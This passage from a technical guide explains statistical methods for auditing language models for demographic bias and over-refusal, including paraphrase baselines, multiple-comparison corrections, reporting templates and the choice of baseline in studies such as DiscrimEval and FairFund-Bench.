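where Δ is the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for the paraphrase, *d* is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is random error. Without this coding, a bias against women would raise some scores and lower others, and much of it would cancel out. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰.

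If a model assigns equal probability to "professor" and "nurse" for a biography, a shift of −0.5 lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few biographies are that evenly balanced for the models, so the gender swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The bias is consistent but rarely changes the outcome in this task. It could matter more where a system ranks people by score or where many cases are close.

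### Whether the paraphrase baseline is too strict

Paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning. In one MedPerturb case, the paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache", which a doctor might read as slightly worse. If such changes affect the answers for good reason, they inflate the baseline, so a real gender effect has to be larger to exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their null results as a failure to distinguish the effect of an edit from the effect of rewording.

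Auditors can reduce the problem by screening paraphrases before they see the answers. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), one model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others independently checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and task constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that failed any check, which left 262. They also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves. They found no reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models they tested.

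Small samples are a more serious limitation. MedPerturb has 100 cases, and the corrected significance threshold was about 0.004. If a gender edit and a paraphrase each flipped about 10% of answers independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, and the gender edit would have to flip roughly 11 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase for the difference to be significant. The divergence measures are more sensitive, but 115 non-significant tests on 100 cases can't establish that gender makes no difference. The models are also old. Larger models tended to react less to rewording, so an effect that can't be distinguished from the paraphrase's effect on Llama 3.1 8B might be distinguishable on a model that reacts less to rewording.

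A model can also pass the test and still serve patients poorly. A model that changes 14% of its diagnoses after a harmless rewording is unreliable for every patient. If some groups tend to write in a style that the model handles badly, they will get worse advice even when stating their race or gender doesn't change the model's answers.

### A procedure for auditors

1. Decide in advance whether the audit is about extra sensitivity to an attribute, worse treatment of one group, or both. Sensitivity requires an unsigned measure and worse treatment requires a signed one.
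2. Prepare the original, the demographic edit and at least one paraphrase of every case. Several paraphrases are better, since a single one may be unusually disruptive. Add an irrelevant detail in the same position if the edit inserts a label.
3. Match the paraphrase to the share of tokens that the edit changes, report how close the match is, and discard paraphrases that alter the meaning.
4. Use the same cases in every condition. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded instructions in part of their hiring audit, the racial contrast seemed to shift by 0.32 rating points. The shift shrank to 0.01 once they compared the same applications, because Black and White names had initially appeared on different ones.
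5. Send the prompts in random order, at the settings the real product uses, and repeat each version several times. Calculate the flip rate from repetition separately for each decision.
6. Include a negative control and planted effects of several sizes, so that readers can see how small a bias the audit would detect.
7. Compare the demographic edit directly with the paraphrase. For a signed test, subtract the paraphrase's average shift as well, because rewording can push answers in one direction, as it did on MMLU.
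8. Report the results for repetition, paraphrase and demographic edit side by side, with confidence intervals and the number of flips in each direction. If the demographic edit does not exceed the paraphrase, describe the effect as indistinguishable from rewording at this sample size, and state the smallest difference the audit could have found.

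## Testing differences and reporting the baseline

In the invented refusal audit, the model refused one, two, three or four groups significantly too often, depending on the baseline. Those counts used the single-test threshold, a z-score beyond ±1.96. Correcting for the number of tests lowers two of the four counts. The size of the correction also depends on the baseline, because each baseline requires a different set of comparisons.

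### A procedure for each baseline

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Pallmann and Hothorn, in *Analysis of means (ANOM)*, show that several well-known procedures are versions of one method for holding this rate at a chosen level, usually 5%. The procedures differ in which mistakes they guard against:

- Dunnett's test compares every other group with one reference group. It limits the chance of wrongly declaring any group different from the reference.
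- Analysis of means compares each group with the average. It limits the chance of wrongly declaring any group different from the average.
- Hsu's procedure compares each group with the best group, without assuming that the auditor knows which group is best. It limits the chance that any group's true gap from the best lies outside its interval.
- Tukey's test compares all pairs, and limits the chance of wrongly declaring any two groups different.
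- A one-sample test compares one group's rate with a fixed standard. It controls only its own error, so an auditor who tests four groups against a ceiling still has to correct for four tests.

The Bonferroni correction is simpler and works for every baseline. It divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with three comparisons each needs a p-value below 0.0167, or a z-score beyond ±2.39. Applied to the invented audit, it gives:

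| Baseline | Matching procedure | Comparisons | z needed (Bonferroni) | Refused too often, uncorrected | Refused too often, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group (A) | Dunnett | 3 | 2.39 | D | D |
| Average user | Analysis of means | 4 | 2.50 | B, D | D |
| Best group (C) | Hsu | 3 | 2.39 | A, B, D | B, D |
| 2% ceiling | One-sample tests | 4 | 2.50 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The counts change from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 1, 2 and 4. The differences between group B and the average (z = 2.12) and between A and C (z = 2.25) are no longer significant. The threshold for all six pairs is 2.64, and only the D–C, B–C and D–A gaps exceed it.

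Bonferroni is slightly too strict because all three comparisons with A share A's sampling error, so they tend to be wrong together. Dunnett's test accounts for this and lowers the threshold to about 2.35, which changes no verdict here. For analysis of means, Pallmann and Hothorn found that exact thresholds add at most 3 to 5% to the power unless there are very few groups with tiny samples. They warn that this may not hold when the groups' results are correlated, as they are when an auditor sends the same requests in several versions.

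Auditors should also check the default baseline in analysis of means. The standard version weights groups by sample size, so in the invented audit it would compare each group with 6.75% instead of the user-weighted 6.25%.

Adding groups raises the threshold for every comparison with the reference group. *Multiple Comparisons with the Best, with Economic Applications* (Horrace and Schmidt, 2000) gives thresholds of 1.96 for two groups, 2.44 for five, 2.81 for 15 and 3.29 for 100.

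A correction covers only the comparisons that the auditor counts. An auditor who tried all four baselines and reported the most striking one would have made 14 comparisons. The threshold would then be 2.91, so D's gap from A (z = 2.79) would no longer be significant. Wang advises auditors to specify a few primary comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. For large exploratory searches, auditors can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

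### When the best group is uncertain

Picking the best group as the baseline after seeing the results exaggerates the gaps, because luck helps decide which group looks best. Suppose the model's true refusal rate for harmless requests were 6% in all four groups. With 1,200 requests per group, the lowest measured rate would average 5.3%, and the other three groups would look about 0.9 points worse on average.

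If all four true rates were equal and the auditor tested those three gaps at the usual threshold, at least one would be significant in about 20% of audits. Correcting for three comparisons would reduce this only to about 8%, because finding the lowest of four rates involves comparing every pair. Tukey's threshold, which is 2.57 for four groups, reduces it to 5%. In the invented audit, the gaps between B and C and between D and C exceed this threshold.

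Hsu's procedure, as Horrace and Schmidt describe it, accounts for uncertainty about which group is best. The analyst first lists every group that could be the best, dropping a group only if another beats it by more than the margin of error. The interval for each group's gap from the best then has to allow for every group on the list.

In the invented audit, A's refusal rate is 2 points above C's and the margin is 2.1, so either could be the best group. B and D are ruled out. D's gap from the best group is between 0.5 and 7.4 points, and B's is between 0 and 6.3. If the auditor had known in advance that C was best, the intervals would have been 2.6 to 7.4 for D and 1.7 to 6.3 for B. Horrace and Schmidt note that the wider intervals are cautious. In simulations, intervals meant to be right 90% of the time were often right more than 99% of the time.

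The procedure has more than one version. Horrace and Schmidt prefer two-sided intervals, as above. Minitab's *What is Hsu's MCB?* describes a version that compares each group with the best of the others and treats an interval ending at zero as a significant difference. This version is effectively a one-sided test with a threshold of about 2.1, so A would count as significantly worse than C. Auditors should therefore state which version they used. They also have to tell the software that the lowest refusal rate is best.

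### Why the gap between best and worst is too large

Many audits summarise their results as the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. This gap can't be negative, and chance makes some measured rates higher than others, so it is usually above zero even when a model treats every group alike. It also tends to grow with the number of groups.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated audits of a system with a true error rate of 10% in every language. These are the average gaps they found between the best and worst language, in percentage points:

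| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A developer who extended an audit from 5 to 20 languages, with 100 cases per language, would see the gap grow by about 4 points even if the system treated every language the same.

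An ordinary bootstrap interval, which resamples the cases and recalculates the gap each time, does not solve the problem. In the simulations with ten languages, it never contained a true gap of zero, and it contained a true gap of 10 points only 64 to 76% of the time instead of 95%.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The auditor shuffles the outcomes among the groups many times, keeping each group's sample size, and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The average shuffled gap estimates the gap that chance alone would produce, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. In the invented audit, chance would produce a gap of about 1.5 points, so the observed gap of 5 points exceeds it by about 3.5. If the prompts came from templates, the auditor should shuffle whole templates.

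Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) had already shown in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that six common summaries of disparity are too large on average. These include the differences and ratios between the highest and lowest groups that Fairlearn calculates. For the variance between groups, they give an exact relationship:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates.

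Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance removes the bias due to sampling error. In the invented audit, the measured variance is 4.92 and the average squared standard error is 0.52, so the corrected variance is 4.40. If the same four refusal rates had come from only 100 requests per group, the term to subtract would be 6.26. This is more than the measured variance, so the best estimate of the true variance would be zero.

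Bootstrap intervals need a larger correction, because resampling adds the sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts roughly twice as much as the single correction. In their simulation of 100 equally sized groups whose true results differed, nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time without correction, 68% with the single correction and 95% with the double correction.

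The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. With uncorrected intervals, its true positive rate (the share of high earners it identified) appeared to vary by race and by age, though one age group contained only 0.1% of the test data. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so they were consistent with no variation.

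### How many prompts each group needs

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, at a baseline error rate of 10%, an audit needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per group. These figures are nearly the same whether the audit covers 5, 10 or 20 groups.

The requirement applies to every cell the auditor wants to compare. An audit of ten languages that reports two kinds of error on four topics has 80 cells, so it would need about 64,000 cases to detect 5-point shortfalls in all of them.

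The invented audit was too small for some of its comparisons. If the true refusal rates for A and B were 6% and 8%, an audit with 1,200 requests per group would find a significant difference only about half the time, even without correction. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,550 requests per group. Detecting the 1-point difference between B and D equally reliably would take about 12,000 per group.

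### Letting readers test the missing pairs

When a report compares every group with one reference group, readers usually can't calculate the standard errors of the differences between the other groups, because reports rarely include the necessary covariances (measures of how estimates vary together).

Quasi-variances solve this problem with one extra number per group, including the reference group. The analyst calculates them so that, for any two groups *i* and *j*,

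standard error of the difference ≈ √( quasi-variance of *i* + quasi-variance of *j* ).

Gayle and Lambert (2007) demonstrate the method in *Using Quasi-variance to Communicate Sociological Results from Statistical Models*. They used UK census records for 1.1 million people to predict who reported good health, with the North East of England as the reference region. The log-odds were 0.09 higher in the North West and 0.12 higher in Yorkshire and the Humber. The difference between these two regions is significant (p = 0.001), with a standard error of 0.0083 calculated from their quasi-variances, 0.0000294 and 0.0000400. A reader who saw only the printed 95% intervals might conclude that the regions didn't differ, because the intervals overlapped (0.07 to 0.11 and 0.10 to 0.14).

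A small reference group makes the problem worse. Another of their examples uses synthetic data on married women's employment, with 13 women aged 18 to 20 as the reference group. No other age group differed significantly from this one, yet women aged 21 to 25 differed significantly from those aged 26 to 30 (p = 0.026). Similarly, an auditor who used a rare dialect as the reference could miss real disparities between common dialects.

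When an audit compares raw rates from independent samples, each group's quasi-variance is its own squared standard error. Quasi-variances are most useful when the auditor has adjusted the results for other factors, such as the topic of the request.

### When the standard comes from annotators

A ceiling of 2% has no sampling error, but measuring over-refusal usually requires people to decide which requests are harmless. If one in every 50 requests they labelled harmless was actually harmful, a model that refused only those harmful requests would have a measured over-refusal rate of 2%.

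*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) measures how much such labels matter, using a six-language benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in text. Two annotators had labelled nearly every text, and the benchmark's producers had turned their labels into a single answer key. Experts later relabelled a sample from scratch. The researchers treated each annotator's labels as a model's output and scored them against both the original key and the experts' labels, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises missed and false detections.

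Switching from the original key to the experts' key lowered one annotator's score by 4.95 points and the other's by 2.00. In Hindi, the first annotator led by 3.97 points under the original key but trailed by 1.30 under the experts' key. The change in the margin was significant but the 1.30-point deficit was not, so the experts' key does not show that the second annotator was better.

The main cause was an undocumented software default that kept the first annotator's labels 98.7% of the time when the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated. The original key was therefore partly a copy of the labels it was used to score. After the researchers excluded texts where the key matched either annotator, only 135 remained, too few to show whether any effect would persist without the copying. The scores came from human labels in a single benchmark, so effects on language models could be larger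 or smaller. Where the separate annotations still exist, an auditor can run the same check by rescoring the model against each set and reporting how much the result changes.

Errors in coding the model's answers can instead shrink the measured difference between groups. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give an example in which 14% of sentences in one group and 6% in another express a value. A classifier that finds half of the sentences expressing the value and wrongly flags 5% of the rest reports 11.3% and 7.7%, reducing the gap from 8 percentage points to 3.6.

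If a detector's error rates are the same in every group, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A refusal detector that caught 90% of refusals and wrongly flagged 1% of answers would shrink the 5-point gap between D and C to 4.45 points. With the same detector, a model that refused 1.2% of harmless requests would appear to refuse about 2.1% and so would wrongly fail a fixed ceiling of 2%.

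When error rates differ between groups, applying the same correction to every group can exaggerate the gaps between them, by up to 3.9 times in Yeste and Rosso's data. Correcting each group's estimate with human-labelled texts from that group worked better, detecting 86% of the significant differences between languages, compared with 49% for simple counts.

### A reporting template

The entries below are for the invented refusal audit, assuming that the auditor chose group A in advance.

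| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model refuse harmless requests from any group more often than from the largest group? |
| Primary baseline and reason | Group A, because 70% of users belong to it |
| When chosen | In a dated plan, before the auditor sent any prompts |
| Raw results, with 95% intervals | A: 72 of 1,200, 6.0% (4.8 to 7.5)<br>B: 96 of 1,200, 8.0% (6.6 to 9.7)<br>C: 48 of 1,200, 4.0% (3.0 to 5.3)<br>D: 108 of 1,200, 9.0% (7.5 to 10.8) |
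| Differences from A, in points | B: +2.0 (−0.5 to 4.5)<br>C: −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.1)<br>D: +3.0 (0.4 to 5.6) |
| Correction | Bonferroni for three comparisons, 5% overall |
| Rival baseline | 2% ceiling; all four groups exceed it after correction for four tests |
| Smallest detectable difference | About 3.5 points above A, with 80% power after correction |
| Independence of prompts | 1,200 separately written requests per group, with no shared templates |
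| Labelling | Who labelled the requests and answers, how they settled disagreements, and the detector's error rates in each group |

The intervals for the raw rates are Wilson intervals, which Wang recommends because the simpler formula fails for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model refused none of 50 requests, the simpler formula would give a margin of error of zero, but the Wilson interval would extend up to 7.1%. The upper end would fall below 2% only after 189 requests without a refusal.

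The template includes intervals for the differences because readers can't judge a difference by whether two groups' intervals overlap. The intervals for A and C overlap, but a single test of the difference between A and C is significant.

An audit of a safety filter should report missed harm as well as false alarms. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, one small filter wrongly flagged 23% of harmless messages in Hindi written in Latin script, its lowest rate across eleven languages. It also missed 72% of the implicitly hateful messages in that language, its highest rate. An audit that measured only false alarms would have made Hindi speakers look like the best-served group.

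### Extra details for a human baseline

Published checklists include extra reporting items when the baseline is human behaviour. *BetterBench* (2024), a scoring scheme for benchmarks, gives full marks only if the developers state human performance and explain how they measured it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for the uncertainty of the human result and any important differences between the human test and the model's. It also calls for developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as results from earlier models.

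*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the model. It also proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits claims about people in general, but an audit of medical advice may need doctors as its baseline. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) says reports should explain which choices of prompts, scoring and settings make a comparison fair, and how their comparative claims allow for uncertainty.

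Current practice falls well short of these standards. Of the 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline in *HumanVQA*, 47 give a numerical score, but only one states the resolution of the screen on which people saw the images.

### A poor and a good results sentence

A poor sentence about the invented audit would be:

> The model refuses users in group B twice as often (p < 0.001).

The arithmetic is correct if the baseline is group C, but the sentence does not name C or give either refusal rate, and a reader can't tell whether the auditor picked C after seeing the results. A better sentence would be:

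> The model refused 8.0% of harmless requests from group B (96 of 1,200) and 6.0% from group A (72 of 1,200), the baseline chosen in advance. The difference was 2.0 points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.5, corrected for three comparisons). B's rate was also 6.0 points above the 2% ceiling (95% interval 4.3 to 8.2, corrected for four comparisons).

This version shows that the model refuses B far more often than the ceiling allows, but that the audit did not settle whether the model refuses B more often than A.

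## Baselines in fairness audits of language models

DiscrimEval uses a 60-year-old white man as the baseline for every comparison. Yang and colleagues kept that baseline in their re-analysis and could not separate the effects of race and gender from those of rewording. A different baseline would have changed the original findings even without rewording.

### Comparing everyone with a 60-year-old white man

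In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues built DiscrimEval to test Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They had a language model propose 96 decisions, each about one person, and kept 70, including whether to approve a loan, grant parole or go on a date. A "yes" is always the better outcome for the person. The researchers filled in each question with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts.

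They recorded how likely the model was to answer "yes" rather than "no", converted this to log-odds and fitted a regression. A group's "discrimination score" is its log-odds minus those for a 60-year-old white man. If he had a 50% chance of a "yes", someone from a group with a score of +1 would have a 73% chance. But the questions were designed to lean towards "yes", and the same score would raise a 95% chance to only 98%.

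Tamkin and colleagues chose "white" and "male" as baselines because those groups were historically privileged. They chose age 60 for convenience, since it is the average of the nine ages tested.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers called the first result positive discrimination and the second negative discrimination. The pattern largely held when they rewrote the questions in other styles, although emotional wording made the scores larger and formal bullet points made them smaller.

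If the baseline were the average profile, the conclusion about race would change. All four non-white groups scored above zero, so the average of the five races is also above zero, and white people, at zero, fall below it. "Positive discrimination towards four groups" would become "negative discrimination against white people". A non-white group with a small positive score could also fall below the average.

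In Yang and colleagues' rerun on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Black people scored 1.00 above the baseline, which was the score for White people. If the other three groups scored between 0 and 1.00 above that baseline, the average of all five groups would be between 0.20 and 0.80. White people would then be 0.20 to 0.80 below the average, and Black people would be 0.20 to 0.80 above it.

This calculation gives each race the same weight, as DiscrimEval's prompts do. With a weight of 60% for white people, their shortfall would halve.

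For age, the baseline is already the average. The original regression fits a straight line through age, so a penalty for people over 60 is also a bonus for people under 60. An auditor could describe the same slope as discrimination against the old or in favour of the young. In the Llama rerun, which scored each age separately, people aged 20 scored +0.06 and people aged 100 scored −0.72, so "penalises the very old" describes that model better.

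*FAIRE* (2025), an audit of how models evaluate CVs, gives average ranks by race, so the two baselines can be compared directly. In the results for one model, which ranked applicants from five groups, the average rank is 3.

| Applicants | Average rank | From White applicants | From the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Black | 2.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Hispanic | 3.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
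| Asian | 3.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Native American | 3.7 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

With White applicants as the baseline, the other four groups each differ by roughly one place or more. If the baseline is the average instead, three groups are almost exactly at it, and only White and Native American applicants differ noticeably.

When an attribute has only two categories, swapping the baseline changes only the sign of the gap, but it can still change how the main finding is presented. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) tests 18 models on credit, hiring and rental applications, with White people and men as reference levels. Black applicants received significantly higher ratings from 13 models for credit, 15 for hiring and 16 for rentals. For women, the counts were 10, 8 and 8. The title instead presents the gap as low ratings for the reference group.

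Those tests have no correction for multiple comparisons, but 154 of the 270 tests across all five attributes were significant, far more than the about 14 expected by chance.

### Explicit labels and unmarked prompts

A White baseline is harder to interpret if the word "White" itself affects the model. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial adjectives into sentences and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For example, they put a race before "cartoonist" in a sentence defining a cartoonist as someone who specialises in drawing cartoons. For each of six groups, they measured how often the models wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, then subtracted the mean rate across the six groups.

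On one of the three template sets, most models made this mistake significantly more often than average when the text named White people. The pattern was similar but less consistent on the other two sets. It also appeared when the researchers prompted models directly instead of training them for the task first.

Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute this to what linguists call markedness. English-language writers often mention a person's race only when the person is not White. They write "president" and "Black president", but seldom "White president". A model trained on such text may therefore treat an explicit mention of a White person's race as unusual, and so make more errors.

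The researchers present this as a hypothesis and did not test whether rarer phrases cause more errors. It also doesn't explain why many of the models made similar errors on text about African Americans, whose race writers mention more often. The models were also old, and none had received the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and harmless. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates averaged 21 percentage points for Llama 2 13B but 2 points for the newer Llama 3 8B.

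If the hypothesis is right, an explicit White baseline can hide a disparity. Suppose a model wrongly labels 5% of sentences as negative when they mention no race, 9% when they mention a White person and 10% when they mention a Black person. The error rate for sentences that mention a Black person is then 1 percentage point higher than for those that mention a White person, but 5 points higher than for those that mention no race.

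Neither number isolates the effect of being Black. The first compares one unusual treatment with another, and the second includes the effect of mentioning any label at all. An auditor can estimate that effect by inserting an irrelevant label, such as the invented nationality that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. If the invented label raised the error rate to 8%, 3 of the 5 percentage points would probably come from having a label.

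An unmarked prompt isn't necessarily neutral either, since a model may treat an unspecified person as White or male. Kohankhaki and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers suspected this of their model. GPT-3's text was less positive about people it described as White than about most other groups, and the developers thought text with no stated race might better reflect how the model portrayed White people. Auditors should therefore not describe an unmarked prompt as being about nobody in particular.

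The same problem could affect DiscrimEval, whose baseline prompts include the word "white". When Tamkin and colleagues used names instead of labels, the advantage for non-white groups was much smaller, and it was no longer significant for Black people. Part of the original effect may have been a reaction to the word "white". But names signal race more weakly than labels do, which could also explain the smaller advantage.

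### When other candidates become the baseline

Each DiscrimEval question is about one person. A recruiter who asks a model to rank four applicants uses a different baseline, because each applicant's result depends on the other three. Applicants rated separately can all receive high ratings, but in a ranking without ties, one applicant can move up only if another moves down.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether this difference explains why earlier audits disagreed. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and varied the name to signal one of four races and one of two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals and divided $10,000 among them. In "transparent" comparisons of race, the appeals differed only in the name. In "disguised" comparisons, they also told different stories, which Lukk rotated so that no race always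 had the stronger one.

When the models rated appeals individually, they favoured Black claimants over White claimants by 0.09 points, Hispanic claimants by 0.06 and Asian claimants by 0.05. When they ranked appeals, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White claimants (95% interval 0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, which was not quite significant, and Black claimants showed no difference. All these effects are small, but whether the models favoured Asian or White claimants depended on the format.

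When dividing money, most models gave every claimant the same amount in transparent comparisons of race or gender. In disguised comparisons they seldom did so for race, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. An equal share among four claimants would be $2,500, so the larger gap is about 5% of a share.

That increase may be partly noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap. Like the gap between the best and worst groups, this average is above zero even when models have no bias, because chance alone produces gaps. Claimants with different stories also get different amounts for reasons unrelated to race, which makes the chance gaps larger.

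Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using the same names, and did not find it. Their main test compared the Black–White gap in hiring ratings with the gap in hiring rankings. The difference was 0.01 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17), so the test alone could not exclude a reversal as small as Lukk's. An extension with another 12,000 ranked places provided stronger evidence, ruling out a hiring penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants.

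They also reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. The estimates were in the same directions as his, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the aid appeals, or it may be too small to detect reliably with five models.

The two studies also differ on what equal treatment shows. Lukk found that models almost never split money equally when the claimants differed in the cause of their hardship, even in transparent comparisons. He suggested that models recognise tests of race and gender and give the socially desirable answer, but acknowledged that equal shares may simply be correct. Vohra and Ravikiran let models give tied ranks and added a better control, with candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Models tied all of these candidates, as they did all candidates who differed only in race.

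A hobby is irrelevant to the decision, but the cause of someone's hardship is arguably relevant. The models therefore seem to have given equal treatment in the hobby comparisons because the cases did not differ in any relevant way. Recognising the requests as tests could still have contributed. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what the requests were for, 89% of the answers about the hobby comparisons also described a fairness or bias test.

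List order also affected rankings in the same study. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, more than the 0.067-position penalty in Lukk's rankings. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first would include that advantage in the baseline.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found much larger effects of comparison. They converted existing bias tests into two versions, one with a yes-or-no question about a single group and one with a forced choice between two groups, and ran both on 19 open-weight models. The prompts gave no information that could justify preferring either group. Their "parity gap" is the rate at which a model favours one group minus the rate at which it favours the other, so zero means equal treatment and 1 means the model always favours the same group.

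In a test of whether models give someone an advantage, such as a job, Llama 3.1 70B had a parity gap of almost zero when asked about women and men separately. When forced to choose between a woman and a man, it had a gap of 0.77 in favour of women, so it chose the woman about 88% of the time. Gaps varied widely across the other models, and two of the ten main models had gaps of only 0.03 and 0.04. Asking models to reason step by step usually made the forced-choice gaps larger. Without that instruction, Llama's gap fell to 0.24.

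The three audits differ in several ways at once:

| Feature | Aid appeals | Hiring, lending and triage | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Information about the people | Detailed appeals | Realistic application files | Nothing that justifies a choice |
| Ties | Possible only when dividing money | Allowed in rankings | Not allowed in the main test |
| Effect of comparison | Small, with one significant reversal | No reversal detected | Often large, usually a stronger preference |

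The rule on ties probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a model has a very slight preference for one of two applicants. In an isolated test, it gives both a 4 out of 5 and says "yes" to hiring either, so the test shows no gap. If it has to choose between them, it may pick the same applicant every time, which gives a parity gap of 1. Forced choice is therefore sensitive to consistent preferences but measures their strength poorly. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two formats when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer.

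Letting the model decline to choose changes the result again. Llama 3.1 70B chose "Prefer not to answer" 92% of the time when the same test included that option. The parity gap was 0.33 among its remaining answers, but only about 0.03 across all answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option rarely shifts the gap by more than 5 points, even counting only the remaining answers. Their results for gender don't support this, since the gap moved by at least 5 points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test.

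They advise researchers to use forced choices as a stress test, and developers to have models assess people one at a time where possible. This is reasonable advice, but an auditor should test the format that the product uses. If a recruiter's software ranks applicants against each other, rating them individually will not show how the software treats them.

### When equal treatment is the wrong standard

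All these audits judge a gap of zero to be ideal, but for some questions that judgement is wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They count DiscrimEval among the 32 and point out that, by its standard, a model should recommend going on a date with someone regardless of the person's gender or age.

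US law sometimes requires or permits different treatment. Compulsory military service applies to men only. An employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that gives the same answer about the hijab and the cap would pass a test of equal treatment but misstate the law.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They use two measures:

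- Difference awareness is the share of the first half in which the model picks the correct group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by itself plus the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half.

Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second 1,000. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Contextual awareness penalises a model that scores well on difference awareness by drawing distinctions everywhere.

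Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on DiscrimEval and another established benchmark, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions meant to reduce bias, including one that tells the model it is illegal to consider protected characteristics, usually lowered difference awareness. Tamkin and colleagues had used similar instructions to cut Claude 2.0's average discrimination score to about 0.15. Such instructions therefore look like an improvement when the baseline is equal treatment, but a deterioration when it is the correct answer to each question.

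Four of the eight sets have factual answers, for example about law or religious demographics. The other four depend on values. One has questions about whether an occupation should make a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans, and its answer key supports extra effort for under-represented groups. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject that key. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose and not to average across them. They also excluded refusals, which were rare in their tests, but refusal rates can differ by group in other settings.

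### Equal shares or labour-force shares

An auditor who asks a model to invent people in various occupations must decide how many should belong to each group. Wang and colleagues' review shows that researchers rarely settle this. It lists 19 benchmarks that test what models associate with each group, such as the occupations they give to women and men, and count any difference as bias. Only four tests of this kind use a baseline in which groups differ, including one that compares the model's output with actual employment rates. None of these tests specifies in the prompt whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

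One of Wang and colleagues' own question sets uses a third baseline, each group's share of the whole workforce. The questions are about which group is over-represented in an occupation by more than 10% compared with that share.

These three baselines can give three different results. Suppose Black people hold 13% of all jobs and 25% of the jobs in one occupation. A model generates 1,000 fictional workers in that occupation, assigns each to one of five racial groups, and makes 180 of them (18%) Black.

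| Baseline | Value | Difference in points | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for five groups | 20% | −2 | −1.65 |
| Share of the whole workforce | 13% | +5 | 4.12 |
| Share of the occupation | 25% | −7 | −5.76 |

The model is close to equal shares, significantly over-represents Black workers compared with the workforce, and significantly under-represents them compared with the occupation. (The z-scores treat the employment figures as exact.)

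A group's actual share of an occupation is the right baseline for judging whether a model exaggerates or understates existing patterns. It is a poor standard for fairness because it carries over any past discrimination in hiring. Equal shares may suit a children's book meant to show that every job is open to everyone, but the size of each share depends on how many groups the auditor defines. With five groups, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have to account for a fifth of the characters.

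### Equally poor results

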